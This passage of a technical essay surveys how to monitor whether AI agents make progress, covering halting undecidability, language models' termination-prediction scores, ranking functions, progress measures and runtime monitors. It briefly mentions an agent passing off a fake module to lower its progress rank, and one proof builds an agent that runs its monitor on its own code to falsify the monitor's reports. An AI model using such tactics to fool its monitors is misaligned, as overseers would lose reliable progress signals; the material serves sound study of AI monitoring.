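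The argument that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too is right for a single input, since one can run the system to the end and look at the result. For all inputs, it depends on the assumption that inputs have a fixed length of L bits, which leaves 2^L cases to check. Without that assumption, the argument fails. For example, an agent could take a number n, run a fixed program P for n steps, and make a useful edit only if P has halted by then. This agent halts on every input, but deciding whether it makes a useful edit on any input would require deciding whether P ever halts, which no general test can do.

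Melo and colleagues say that halting does not guarantee alignment, and it doesn't guarantee progress either. Their proposal to start from components with proven properties, and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, is more useful here. Rice's theorem rules out a test for arbitrary programs, but a developer can still write a program and its proof together. The proof may be arbitrarily hard to find, but once written it can be checked mechanically.

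### Monitors that may answer "don't know"

A monitor can also avoid errors by giving no verdict when its analysis is inconclusive. Many program analysis tools work this way and can be very useful. But Franco and Gershenson show that any method that never wrongly certifies an agent as safe will fail to certify some safe agent that only ever makes the same harmless request.

Their proof can easily be adapted to show that a monitor whose reports are always correct must miss some agents that will never make progress again. Suppose such a monitor studies an agent's code and may at some point report "this agent will never make progress again". An agent can be built with a finished module in reserve. At its tenth step it runs the monitor on its own code for ten steps, at its eleventh for eleven steps, and so on. (A standard theorem guarantees that a program can have access to its own code.) If the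 monitor has issued its report by then, the agent delivers the module, and otherwise it does nothing. Any report would therefore be false, because the agent would respond to it by making progress. Since the monitor's reports are always correct, it never issues one about this agent, and the agent does nothing forever. An engineer could add a special rule to catch this agent, but the improved monitor would miss a new agent that runs the improved monitor in the same way.

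### Language models as termination predictors

None of this determines how often a good predictor is right in practice. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for program-verification tools. The models had to predict whether each program halts on all inputs, which is the level-two question. About 66% of the programs halt on all inputs.

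The competition's scoring penalizes wrong answers heavily. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, and a correct "doesn't terminate" earns 1 if it comes with a valid proof. "Unknown" earns nothing. A wrong "doesn't terminate" loses 16 points, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32. Sultan and colleagues scored both single answers and a cautious method that drew ten answers from the same model and gave "unknown" unless they agreed.

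| System | Single answer | Ten answers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (verification tool, winner in 2025) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (verification tool, second in 2025) | 3,334 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum was 4,079. With the cautious method, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have taken second and third place, but with single answers both would have fallen behind UAutomizer. Much of the cautious method's benefit, especially for the weaker models, came from answering "unknown" more often. The comparison favors the models in one way, because they used far more computing power than the tools, and the tools in another, because Sultan and colleagues checked the models' proofs with one program, whereas the competition accepts a proof if any of several programs does. All the models date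 from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

*CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that two smaller open models answered correctly about 94% of the time on an easier set of programs translated into Python.

### Why good averages are possible

A predictor can be highly accurate despite undecidability, because the theorem only rules out one that is right every time. The theorem also implies that any predictor that always answers makes infinitely many mistakes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a short proof. If the predictor were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of corrections for those programs would make it perfect. The programs it gets wrong can still be a tiny share of all programs.

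Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, study a model of computation in which simple machines read and write symbols on a tape with a left end and no right end. They prove that as the machines get larger, the proportion whose behaviour an algorithm can quickly determine approaches 100%. The reason is trivial: nearly all randomly chosen machines move off the left end of the tape and stop before they do anything interesting. The proof fails for a tape that is endless in both directions.

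*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) shows that every algorithm for deciding whether programs halt gives a wrong answer or none on a share of programs that stays above some positive level as programs get longer. This holds for programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed amount longer than in any other language. In such a language, the exact number of programs of up to n bits that halt takes about n bits to describe. An algorithm that rarely failed would give a close estimate of that number, and therefore a shorter description than is possible. The result also covers algorithms that use random choices, as language models usually do. The share of failures can still be small, because for any target below 100%, such as 99%, some algorithm answers correctly for that share of programs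 at infinitely many program lengths.

An average score therefore depends heavily on which programs are tested. In the tests by Sultan and colleagues, scores fell as programs got longer. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on simple loops but failed on about 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, which do several things at once. An agent is much larger than any program in that competition because its code includes a language model, so the scores are weak evidence of how well anyone could predict an agent's progress.

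The models were also much better at giving the right answer than at proving it. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program doesn't terminate, it gave a valid proof, in the form of a map of an endless path through the program, only 41% of the time. This is a serious weakness for a monitor, because a valid proof can be trusted whoever wrote it, and without one we can rely only on the predictor's record on similar programs. The test didn't require a proof for the answer "terminates". The standard way to prove termination is with a ranking function.

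## Ranking functions and progress measures

A ranking function assigns each state of a program a value that falls at every step and cannot fall forever, so a program that has one must stop. The function can be checked one step at a time, without following any run to its end. A certificate of progress would need to be checkable in the same way.

### Turing's falling quantity

Alan Turing described the idea in June 1949, in a talk at a Cambridge conference for the new EDSAC computer. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text. Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If the sheet shows only the grand total, the checker has to go through the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries, but if it also shows column totals, the checker can check one column at a time. Turing wanted programmers to write down similar intermediate claims about their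 programs.

The example in the talk computes n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, by repeated addition. An outer loop raises a counter r until it reaches n, and an inner loop with a counter s does the additions for each multiplication. To show that the program stops, Turing asked the programmer for a quantity that would "decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops". One suggestion was

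2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k,

where k is a number from 0 to 6 that marks the current place in the program. At one step n − r falls by 1, but r − s rises by 1 and k rises from 1 to 5. The total still falls, because 2⁸⁰ is far more than 2⁴⁰ + 4. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, argues that Turing probably had the Manchester Mark 1 in mind, a computer that stored numbers in units of 40 bits. That fits the factor of 2⁴⁰, which is just too large for one such unit, so a change in the inner count can never outweigh a change in the outer one.

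The talk had little influence at the time. Eighteen years later, Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, stated the method for programs in general and credited it to ideas of Perlis and Gorn. Floyd stressed that termination is a property of the whole program, yet the proof needs only a local argument for each command. (The 1949 program has since had a modern check too. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, verified it with a tool called Why3, using n − r as the falling quantity for the outer loop.)

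One of Floyd's examples computes X divided by Y by repeatedly subtracting Y and counting the subtractions in Q. The rank is X − Q, together with a number for the current position in the program. Dividing 17 by 5 takes three subtractions, so X − Q falls from 17 to 14 and is still far above zero when the program stops. A rank limits the number of steps left, but it can be a very poor estimate of that number.

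### Why a falling rank forces a stop

An order is well-founded if it has no infinite descending sequence. The natural numbers are well-founded. For example, a descending sequence that starts at 12 can fall at most twelve times. A ranking function for a program is a function f from its reachable states to a well-founded order, such that f(s′) < f(s) whenever the program can go from state s to state s′ in one step.

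To prove termination, suppose the program had an infinite run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Then f(s₀) > f(s₁) > f(s₂) > … would be an infinite descending sequence, and a well-founded order has none. So every run is finite. If the ranks are natural numbers, a run from s₀ has at most f(s₀) steps.

The rank has to fall only in states the program can reach, so a proof usually needs some other fact about those states. For example, Floyd's division needs Y to be greater than zero. If Y is 0, subtracting it changes nothing, so Q rises forever and X − Q falls below zero into the negative numbers, which are not well-founded.

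The positive real numbers aren't well-founded either. The sequence 1 + 1/n (2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25, ...) decreases forever without reaching 1. Similarly, a progress bar that closes half of the remaining gap at each update always moves but never reaches the end. Requiring a minimum decrease fixes this. If f is never negative and every step lowers it by at least some fixed ε > 0, then after k steps it is at most f(s₀) − kε, so there can be at most f(s₀)/ε steps.

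A computer stores only finitely many different numbers, so no stored value can fall forever. But a standard 64-bit number has about nine billion billion possible positive values, so at a million decreases a second, it could keep falling for almost 300,000 years.

### Modules left, then subtasks left

The company with the twelve modules can't use the number of modules left as a rank by itself, because most of the agent's steps don't finish a module. Suppose that when the agent opens a module it lists the subtasks it can see, such as converting the date handling, and that each step, which may be dozens of actions, completes either a subtask or the module. The rank can then be a pair of numbers, the modules left and the known subtasks left in the current module. These pairs follow lexicographic order, like words in a dictionary. The pair with fewer modules left is lower, and the subtasks count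 only when both pairs have the same number of modules left.

| Event | Modules left | Known subtasks left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens module 6 | 7 | 2 |
| It converts the date handling | 7 | 1 |
| It converts the file reading | 7 | 0 |
| Module 6 passes, and the agent opens module 7 | 6 | 31 |
| It completes one subtask of module 7 | 6 | 30 |

The rank falls in every row, even where the number of subtasks jumps from 0 to 31. It can't fall forever, so the run must end. The number of modules left never rises, so it can fall at most twelve times. Between two of those falls, only the number of subtasks can fall, and it can fall at most as many times as its value at the start of that stretch.

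No deadline follows from this, because the next module might have more subtasks than any limit the company proposes. The company can set a deadline once the agent has opened the last module. With one module and 31 subtasks left, the run can last at most 32 more steps.

If the company knew that no module has more than 99 subtasks, it could replace the pair with the single number 100 × modules + subtasks, much as Turing used 2⁴⁰. The number starts at 1,299 or less, so the run has at most 1,299 steps. (Counting directly gives 1,200.)

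The pair works only if the agent sees all of a module's subtasks when it opens the module. In real software it would often find more partway through, and the rank would rise. The company could allow for this by adding a third number in the middle, so that the rank lists modules left, discoveries still allowed in this module, and subtasks left. If the agent has 10 subtasks and finds 15 more, the rank goes from (6, 3, 10) to (6, 2, 25), which is a fall. The allowance limits how often the agent may find more work but not how much it finds, so the run must still end and there is still no deadline. However, a fourth discovery counts as a violation, even if the agent has found something it needs to do.

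### When things get worse first

Some programs move away from the end before they move towards it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give a small example. While x is greater than 0, the program subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, it runs like this:

| Round | x | y | −y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | −2 | 2 |
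| 1 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | −5 |

Anyone watching only x would see the program move away from termination for two rounds and then make no progress for one. No linear formula ax + by + c works as a rank. It falls by ay − b each round, which is negative for some values of y unless a is zero. If a is zero, the formula depends only on y, and if it falls as y grows, it must eventually drop below zero, possibly while x is still positive.

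A multiphase ranking function solves the problem, in this case −y followed by x. While −y is zero or more, it must fall, and x may change in any way. Once −y is negative, it must stay negative, and x must fall until the loop ends.

The same thing can happen when the conversion agent replaces the date library that module 7 needs. Modules that passed before may fail for a while, and a count of failing tests would look bad throughout the replacement. The company could instead count the files that still use the old library, and go back to counting failing tests when none are left. But somebody has to know about the two phases beforehand, because an agent that really is breaking things also makes the number of failing tests rise.

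### Every program that halts has a ranking function

For a deterministic program that halts, the number of steps remaining is always a ranking function, because it is a natural number and each step lowers it by one. Floyd called it the most obvious choice. Every such program therefore has a proof of this form, so the method is complete, and a ranking function exists exactly when the program halts.

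The existence of a ranking function is therefore not very informative. The program's code doesn't show how many steps remain, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can determine whether that number exists. To be useful, a ranking function must be one we can compute from the current state and prove to be decreasing, without knowing the future.

Suppose the conversion agent finishes after 412 steps. Anyone can then label each step in the log with the number of steps remaining, so step 340 gets 72. These labels decrease at every step, including a hundred steps in which the agent only switched back and forth between two ways of handling dates, because each wasted step still brought that run closer to its end. So a rank chosen with hindsight fits every run that finished and doesn't distinguish useful work from waste.

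Natural numbers are not always enough when a program has choices. Suppose a program asks a user for a whole number and then counts down from it to zero. Every run ends, but before the user answers, no natural number is a safe limit on the steps remaining. Its starting rank must therefore be above all the natural numbers. The smallest such rank is ω, one of the ordinals, which extend the natural numbers and are still well-founded. From ω the rank can fall to any natural number, but then it has to count down. The company's pair of modules and subtasks works the same way, with each remaining module worth one ω. Turing's talk also gave an ordinal version of its rank, (n − r)ω² + (r − s)ω + k.

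If ranks can be ordinals, the method covers every program whose runs all end. Final states get rank 0, and every other state gets the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all its possible successors. If each state has only finitely many possible successors, natural numbers are enough, because the runs from any given state then have a maximum length. An agent waiting for a person to send a message of any length has, in principle, infinitely many possible next states, so natural numbers may not be enough.

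### Goals that never finish

Some agents have no final state. Suppose the company keeps its agent running after the conversion to handle the engineers' requests, and requires it to eventually answer every one. A monitor can neither confirm nor refute from a finite record that the agent meets this requirement, but a certificate can still imply that it does.

Nils Klarlund extended ranking functions to such requirements with progress measures. *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (Jurdziński and Lazić, 2017) repeats Moshe Vardi's summary that a progress measure "quantifies how close each state is to satisfying a property about infinite computations". Every step must change the measure so that the run converges on the property.

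For the requests, a state is good if no request is open or if the agent has just answered the oldest one. Each step must lower the rank, except that after a good state the rank may restart at any value. The ranks might go 3, 2, 1, then an answer, then 8, 7, 6 and so on. The rank can't fall forever, so good states must keep occurring. Each request has only finitely many older ones ahead of it, so the agent eventually answers it. If the restarts have no upper limit, the engineers know that an answer will come but not when. If the rank never restarts above 40, they also know that the agent will answer the oldest request within about 40 steps.

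Progress measures can also combine several kinds of event. Each state gets a priority, odd for unwelcome events and even for welcome ones, and the highest priority that recurs forever must be even. For the company's agent, priority 1 could mark ordinary work while a request is open, priority 2 a good state, and priority 3 the agent breaking a working module. The agent must then reach good states infinitely often and break working modules only finitely often.

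A measure for this pairs the number of breakages still allowed with the number of steps left before the next good state. When the agent breaks a module, the first number must fall and the second may restart. In a good state, the first number must not rise and the second may restart. On any other step, the pair must fall in lexicographic order.

Marcin Jurdziński defined a progress measure for parity games, in which two players move a token between such states. The measure has one number for each odd priority. If the players are an agent and the outside world, at least one available move must obey the rules in each state where the agent moves, and every possible move must obey them where the world moves. A measure exists for all the states exactly when the agent has a strategy that meets the requirement from any of them, whatever the world does. This division of responsibility seems right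 for an agent that depends on websites and colleagues.

A computer can find the measure for a finite game. Jurdziński's "lifting" algorithm starts every state at the lowest value and keeps raising the values that break a rule. It is called "small progress measures" because it relies on a proof that small values are enough. With n states and d priorities, it takes roughly n^(d/2) steps. Jurdziński and Lazić reduced this to roughly n^(log₂ d) by storing the values more compactly. For 1,000 states and 20 priorities, that cuts the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹³, ignoring smaller factors.

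Both algorithms need a complete list of the states and moves, which nobody could write for an agent built on a language model. Knowing that a measure exists doesn't help much either. Jurdziński and Lazić cite Klarlund and Dexter Kozen, who called the existence of a measure unsurprising, and Vardi, who urged researchers to look for measures with desirable properties instead of merely proving that one exists.

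### Lyapunov functions

Engineers had a similar tool, the Lyapunov function, for systems that change continuously, such as a machine settling into its resting position. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. Under suitable conditions, finding such a function proves that the system approaches the target, so engineers don't have to solve the equations of motion.

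For a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature, V can be the difference between the two temperatures. V always falls, but in the standard model of cooling it never reaches zero. This is the 1 + 1/n problem again, though it hardly matters for coffee, since getting close is enough. To prove that a system arrives within a definite time, we have to show that V falls at some minimum rate until the system gets there.

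### Ranks that fall on average

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that is making progress overall may still take some steps backwards. A ranking supermartingale allows for this by requiring progress only on average. It is a nonnegative function f of the state whose expected value decreases by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step until the agent finishes.

The program then stops with probability 1. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) bounds its expected running time by the initial rank divided by ε. Roughly, this is because each step lowers the rank by at least ε on average, and the total decrease cannot exceed the initial rank.

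*Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný, 2017) uses a program that starts with x = 10. In each round it lowers x by 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise raises it by 1, and it stops when x falls below 1. The average fall is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per round, so the expected number of rounds is at most 10/0.5 = 20, and here it is exactly 20. The standard deviation is almost eight rounds, so it is not unusual for a run to last more than 25.

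If the probabilities are equal, the average fall is zero and the bound no longer applies. The program still stops with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite, as Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024) point out in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*. A company could therefore be certain that such an agent will finish but have no finite average running time to budget for.

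Agrawal and colleagues extended the method to lexicographic ranks. At every step, some component must fall by at least ε on average, and no component ahead of it may rise on average. This also guarantees that the program stops with probability 1, but the expected running time can again be infinite. For programs with linear arithmetic, an algorithm can quickly find linear ranks of this kind.

Completeness is harder to achieve for programs that make random choices. Ranking supermartingales miss some programs that stop with probability 1, including the symmetric random walk. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana gave the first rule proven to cover every such program with discrete choices, provided that the proof can use any true statement of arithmetic.

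Their rule splits the rank into two functions. One measures distance and shows that some finite path leads from every reachable state to the end. The other must not rise on average, which stops the run from drifting away forever. For the walk with equal probabilities, x can serve as both, because it doesn't rise on average and a path to the end always exists (from x = 10, it takes ten downward moves). The distance function alone would prove very little, because an agent may always have a path to success but be extremely unlikely to take it.

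### Finding ranking functions automatically

The traditional way to automate the search is to fix a template. For a linear template, the tool takes f = ax + by + c and uses a constraint solver to look for values of a, b and c that make f fall on every step. Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko gave a complete method for linear ranks on linear loops, and later tools added lexicographic and multiphase templates. The weakness of this approach is that it can't find a rank that the template can't express. Other tools learn candidate ranks from recorded runs and then try to prove them valid.

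Li and colleagues' system RAINFALL, from October 2026, has a language model propose the ranking function and a verifier check it. RAINFALL marks four places in a program's loop where the model must declare variables for the rank, save the old value, compute the new one, and assert that the rank falls, doesn't become negative too early and forces the loop to end. The first of three checks compares the program with the original to make sure the model changed nothing else. The second confirms that the assertions cover all the conditions for a valid rank. In the third, UAutomizer, the verification tool that came second in the 2025 termination competition, tries to prove that the assertions hold on every possible run. If a check fails, the model gets the reason and tries again, up to five times.

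Li and colleagues illustrate the checks with a program that subtracts y from x. In one answer, the model changes "subtract y" to "subtract 1" and gives x as the rank. The proof is correct, but for a different program, and the comparison with the original detects the change. In another answer, the model gives −y and then x − 2 as the rank. UAutomizer finds that when x and y are both 1, both expressions are already negative while the loop is still running. Given this counterexample, the model corrects the rank to −y and then x.

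The main test used 358 C programs that all terminate, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model and 30 minutes for each program.

| Tool | Programs proved to terminate (of 358) |
|---|---|
| RAINFALL and PROTON together | 346 |
| RAINFALL | 333 |
| LOOPY (a language model's proposals, checked but without feedback) | 314 |
| PROTON (winner of the 2026 competition) | 311 |
| UAutomizer | 283 |
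| AProVE (no language model) | 282 |
| PROTON's own small language model, alone | 15 |

RAINFALL's share is 93%. It proved 302 programs at the first attempt and only 31 more after feedback, but without those 31 it would have ranked behind both LOOPY and PROTON. The choice of model also matters. On a subset of 170 programs, it proved 163 with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek, 160 with Claude Opus 4.7 and only 138 with Qwen-Plus.

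Of the nine programs in that subset that RAINFALL missed with DeepSeek, three failed because UAutomizer needed more than the allotted minute to prove a correct candidate. The models may also have seen these public programs in training, although probably not with the assertions that RAINFALL requires. Each program has a single loop, and the proofs ignore the possibility of numbers growing too large for the computer to store, so the 93% would not carry over directly to large, messy software.

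RAINFALL's most useful feature for monitoring is that it does not require trust in the language model. The models that Sultan and colleagues tested gave no proof when they answered "terminates". With RAINFALL, a wrong proposal from the model only wastes time, provided the checks are sound. Turing's programmer and checker divided the work in the same way.

### What an agent's task lacks

To apply this directly to an agent, the company would need a formal description of the agent's state. The state in Li and colleagues' example is two whole numbers. An agent's state includes everything in the model's context, every file it can reach, any database it uses and whatever its colleagues are about to reply. The company can choose a much coarser state, such as the number of modules and subtasks left, and compute a rank from that. But those numbers can be the same whether the agent is about to finish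 module 7 or has misunderstood what module 7 is for.

A proof also requires a description of what each step can do. "Subtract y from x" has one result for any x and y, so UAutomizer can reason about all the possible values at once, before the program runs. There is no comparable description of what a language model will do next. A ranking supermartingale requires only a guaranteed average decrease in every state, but no one knows how to derive that guarantee for an agent either. Past runs can suggest an average decrease, but they don't show that it will hold on the next job or in a part of the current job that the agent hasn't reached.

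A loop has a written condition for when it ends, and RAINFALL's assertions tie the rank to that condition. The acceptance tests give the company a similar condition, though the fake module 9 would also lower the rank. The goal "Grow this business" has no such condition, so a rank for it could fall to zero without anyone agreeing that the job was done.

The company can write down a goal and a coarse state itself, at least for a job like the conversion, but it cannot supply the agent's transitions, so it can't prove in advance that the next step will lower the rank. It can instead have a monitor compute the rank after each step and compare it with the previous rank.

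## Checking a ranking function while the agent runs

No finite record can show that a run will never end, so a monitor can instead check that the rank falls at every step. This requirement is a safety property that implies the run eventually ends, and a single step is enough to show a violation.

Nguyễn, Gilray and colleagues (2019), in *Size-Change Termination as a Contract*, use this approach for ordinary programs and point out that it unavoidably flags some programs that would have ended, because they break the safety property. Any run that breaks a safety property has a prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. But every prefix has some continuation that satisfies a given liveness property, so a property of both kinds would exclude no runs and be trivial. Any safety property that implies a non-trivial liveness property must therefore exclude some runs that would have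 succeeded, and a monitor for it will raise false alarms about them.

### A limit on the length of the run

Suppose the rank is a whole number that starts at r, with r above zero. After each step, the monitor computes the new rank. It stops the run if the rank is zero, and stops it with an alarm if the rank has not fallen. Each step without an alarm lowers the rank by at least 1, so after k such steps the rank is at most r − k. The run therefore ends within r steps, either at rank zero or with an alarm.

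This proof assumes nothing about the agent, because the monitor checks only the steps the agent takes. Each step still needs a time limit. Quitting at rank 4 counts as an alarm, because the agent's rank will not fall again.

The proof shows that the run will end, but not that the agent will succeed. If the rank is the number of failing modules, an agent that does nothing triggers the alarm at its first step, which ends the run within the proof's limit of twelve steps. The proof holds even for a rank unrelated to the task, such as the number of vowels in the agent's latest message.

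The number of steps an agent has left is also a rank, but it falls whatever the agent does. A falling rank is evidence of progress only if a useless agent would fail to lower it. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) uses such a countdown to prove that its loop ends. A counter rises by one each round, and a rule that no setting can switch off stops the loop when the counter reaches its maximum. This theorem replaces a discarded claim that successive drafts converge, and it holds for any sequence of drafts, however bad.

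A rank made of several numbers also guarantees that a run ends. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines such a rank for a harness that can send finished work back for repair. Each task has a fixed number of attempts, and a repair restores the attempts of the tasks it reopens. The rank is the number of repairs left, followed by the number of attempts left. The first number is compared first, so a repair lowers the rank even if it raises the second number. The harness enforces both budgets, so the rank always falls. For twelve modules with five attempts each and three repairs, the limit is (3 + 1) × 12 × 5 = 240 attempts.

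All the modules in a job have to share one repair budget. If each had its own, two modules could send each other back for repair forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues also distinguish between a run ending and a task succeeding, so their harness marks a task as done only when an independent check has accepted it.

### Size-change contracts

Someone has to invent the ranking function, which is often the difficult part. Nguyễn and colleagues avoid this by monitoring the same property for every program. They use the size-change principle of Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram, under which a program terminates if every endless run would make some value shrink infinitely often, which is impossible in a well-founded order.

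Their monitor watches functions that call themselves. At each recursive call, it compares the new arguments with the previous ones and stores the result as a size-change graph. The graph has a strict arrow from an old argument to a new one if the new one is smaller, a weak arrow if they are equal, and no arrow if the new one is larger.

The graphs of two successive calls can be composed into one graph that covers both. It has an arrow from i to k if the first graph has an arrow from i to some j and the second has one from j to k. This arrow is strict if at least one such path contains a strict arrow, and weak otherwise.

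Before each call, the monitor composes the graphs in every unbroken stretch of the current chain of calls. It stops the program if any resulting graph meets two conditions:

- Composing the graph with itself gives the same graph again.
- The graph has no strict arrow from an argument to itself.

A stretch like this could repeat forever without forcing any argument to shrink.

The test catches every endless chain of calls to a function. A function with two arguments has only 81 possible graphs, because each of the four possible arrows is strict, weak or absent. Since the number of graphs is finite, by Ramsey's theorem an endless chain contains an endless series of consecutive stretches that all compose to the same graph. Composing that graph with itself gives the same graph. If the monitor raised no alarm, the graph must have a strict arrow from some argument to itself. That argument would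 then shrink in every stretch, forever, which is impossible.

### The Ackermann function, correct and faulty

The Ackermann function, a standard example in work on termination, takes two whole numbers m and n:

- If m is 0, ack(m, n) = n + 1.
- If m is above 0 and n is 0, ack(m, n) = ack(m − 1, 1).
- Otherwise, ack(m, n) = ack(m − 1, ack(m, n − 1)).

It always terminates, although n can rise along the way. For ack(2, 0), the monitor builds four graphs:

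| Call | Next call | Strict arrows | Weak arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ack(2, 0) | ack(1, 1) | m→m, m→n | none |
| ack(1, 1) | ack(1, 0) | m→n, n→n | m→m, n→m |
| ack(1, 0) | ack(0, 1) | m→m | m→n, n→m |
| ack(1, 1) | ack(0, 2) | m→m, n→m | none |

In the first row, both new arguments are 1, which is smaller than the old m and larger than the old n, so the graph has strict arrows from m to both arguments and none from n. Composing the first two graphs gives strict arrows from m to m and from m to n.

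After the third row, ack(0, 1) returns 2, and so does ack(1, 0). The monitor drops the graphs of these finished calls, and ack(1, 1) then calls ack(0, 2), which returns 3. Every graph, single or composed, has a strict arrow from an argument to itself, so the monitor raises no alarm.

If a programmer forgets to subtract 1 from m in the outer call of the last rule, the rule becomes ack(m, ack(m, n − 1)). The first three rows stay the same, but ack(1, 1) then calls ack(1, 2) instead of ack(0, 2). The new m equals both old arguments, and the new n is larger than both. The graph therefore has two weak arrows, m→m and n→m, and no strict ones. Composing it with itself changes nothing, so the monitor stops the program before ack(1, 2) begins. The alarm is correct because ack(1, 2) would call ack(1, 1), which would call ack(1, 2) again, forever.

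### Results, overhead and false alarms

Nguyễn and colleagues tested the monitor on 28 programs that terminate. Most have fewer than 15 lines, but the largest is a 1,100-line Scheme interpreter, tested while it ran a sorting program. No general method can prove in advance that an interpreter will finish on whatever program it receives, but the monitor needs to check only the program the interpreter is running. On programs that run forever, the monitor raised the alarm after a delay too short to measure.

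One Scheme benchmark had contained an endless loop for decades, but the benchmark's usual input never triggered it. Nguyễn and colleagues found the loop with a static version of their check, which examines the code for all inputs. The runtime monitor checks only the current run, so it would not have detected the loop on the usual input.

The overhead was negligible for programs that do a lot of work between calls, but one version of the monitor slowed tight loops by a factor of about 100. Checking less often reduces the overhead and still catches every endless run, though it catches them later. For an agent, comparing two ranks takes almost no time compared with a call to the model, but computing the rank may require running all twelve acceptance tests.

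The monitor can raise false alarms on very simple programs. Suppose a function counts from 0 up to 5 by calling itself with the arguments (0, 5), (1, 5), (2, 5) and so on. Neither argument shrinks, so the monitor stops the function the first time it calls itself. The programmer can prevent this by supplying a custom order that ranks 5 lowest and 0 highest. Two of the 28 test programs needed a custom order.

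An agent's main loop would fail the test just as quickly, because the record that the model reads grows every round. The method is better suited to code that the agent writes and runs, such as a new module 6 that might call itself forever. To monitor the agent itself, someone still has to choose a quantity that should decrease.

### Certificates for learned controllers

Engineers who use neural networks to control drones or ships often train a second network as a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function. Training pushes the certificate towards meeting its conditions but doesn't guarantee that it meets them everywhere. Proving that it does requires the machine's equations of motion, which engineers may not have.

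In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) check the certificate while the machine runs. They want the machine to be stable, meaning that it gets ever closer to its goal. No one can observe a violation of stability, because a drone that has drifted away for an hour may still turn back. But the certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which must decrease everywhere except at the goal, and a monitor can observe when V increases.

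Strictly, the condition is about how fast V is changing at each instant. The monitor estimates this from two successive observations:

(V(xₙ₊₁) − V(xₙ)) / (tₙ₊₁ − tₙ)

The monitor reports a violation if the result is zero or more and the machine is not at its goal. This check needs no equations of motion, but it has to wait for the next observation and can miss a brief rise between observations. The possible error shrinks in proportion to the time between them. For an agent, the monitor needs no such estimate, because the agent moves in separate steps and the monitor can compare the ranks directly.

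A violation may mean that the machine is unstable or that the certificate itself is wrong. In one test, a ship's controller was already almost perfectly safe, but its certificate often violated its own conditions, so Yu and colleagues retrained only the certificate. Similarly, an alarm about an agent may mean that the agent is stuck or that the company chose a poor rank.

Yu and colleagues also retrained controllers on the states where violations occurred. In a simulation with 1,024 other drones, a delivery drone was in a safe position 93.99% of the time before retraining. Retraining on collisions alone raised this to 96.61%, while retraining on violations of a barrier function, a certificate for safety, raised it to 99.13%. Violations provide more information because many occur before any collision. In a separate test with a Lyapunov function V, retraining raised the share of time in which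 V decreased as required from 83.13% to 91.32%. V was still not a valid certificate, because it failed to decrease as required almost 9% of the time. They do not guarantee that retraining helps, but they saw no case in which it did harm.

### Checking ahead of the current state

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate on states before the machine reaches them. At each observation, the monitor computes a region containing every state the machine could reach within a short time. A verifier then tries to prove that the certificate's conditions hold throughout the region, and the monitor raises a warning if they fail anywhere in it.

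The machine keeps moving during the calculation, so each check must cover a period after the observation. If observations are ε seconds apart and a safety system needs h seconds to react, each check must finish within ε seconds and cover the next 2ε + h seconds. One ε covers the calculation and the other covers the wait until the next result. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict then always guarantees the certificate for at least another h seconds.

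In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, the monitor took under 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. For one of the certificates, a check of all possible states had failed to finish within two hours. The monitor found violations of that certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead, and in 164 when it looked 200 steps ahead. Part of this increase comes from the larger region the satellite could reach in 200 steps. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in that region, but the satellite might never go there.

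The method needs a model of the machine and limits on what the controller can do, such as a maximum thrust. An agent with full access to a computer has no comparable limit. It can delete all twelve modules with one command, so the states it could reach in one step include the worst ones. A harness can impose a limit. If it lets the agent edit only module 7, and no other module uses that code, the next edit can change the number of failing modules by at most one.

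### When the rank only has to fall on average

If a rank only has to fall on average, raising an alarm at the first bad step is too strict. A single rise is weak evidence of a problem, so the monitor has to combine evidence from many steps. An ordinary statistical test is designed for a fixed number of observations, so repeating it after every step makes a false alarm more likely.

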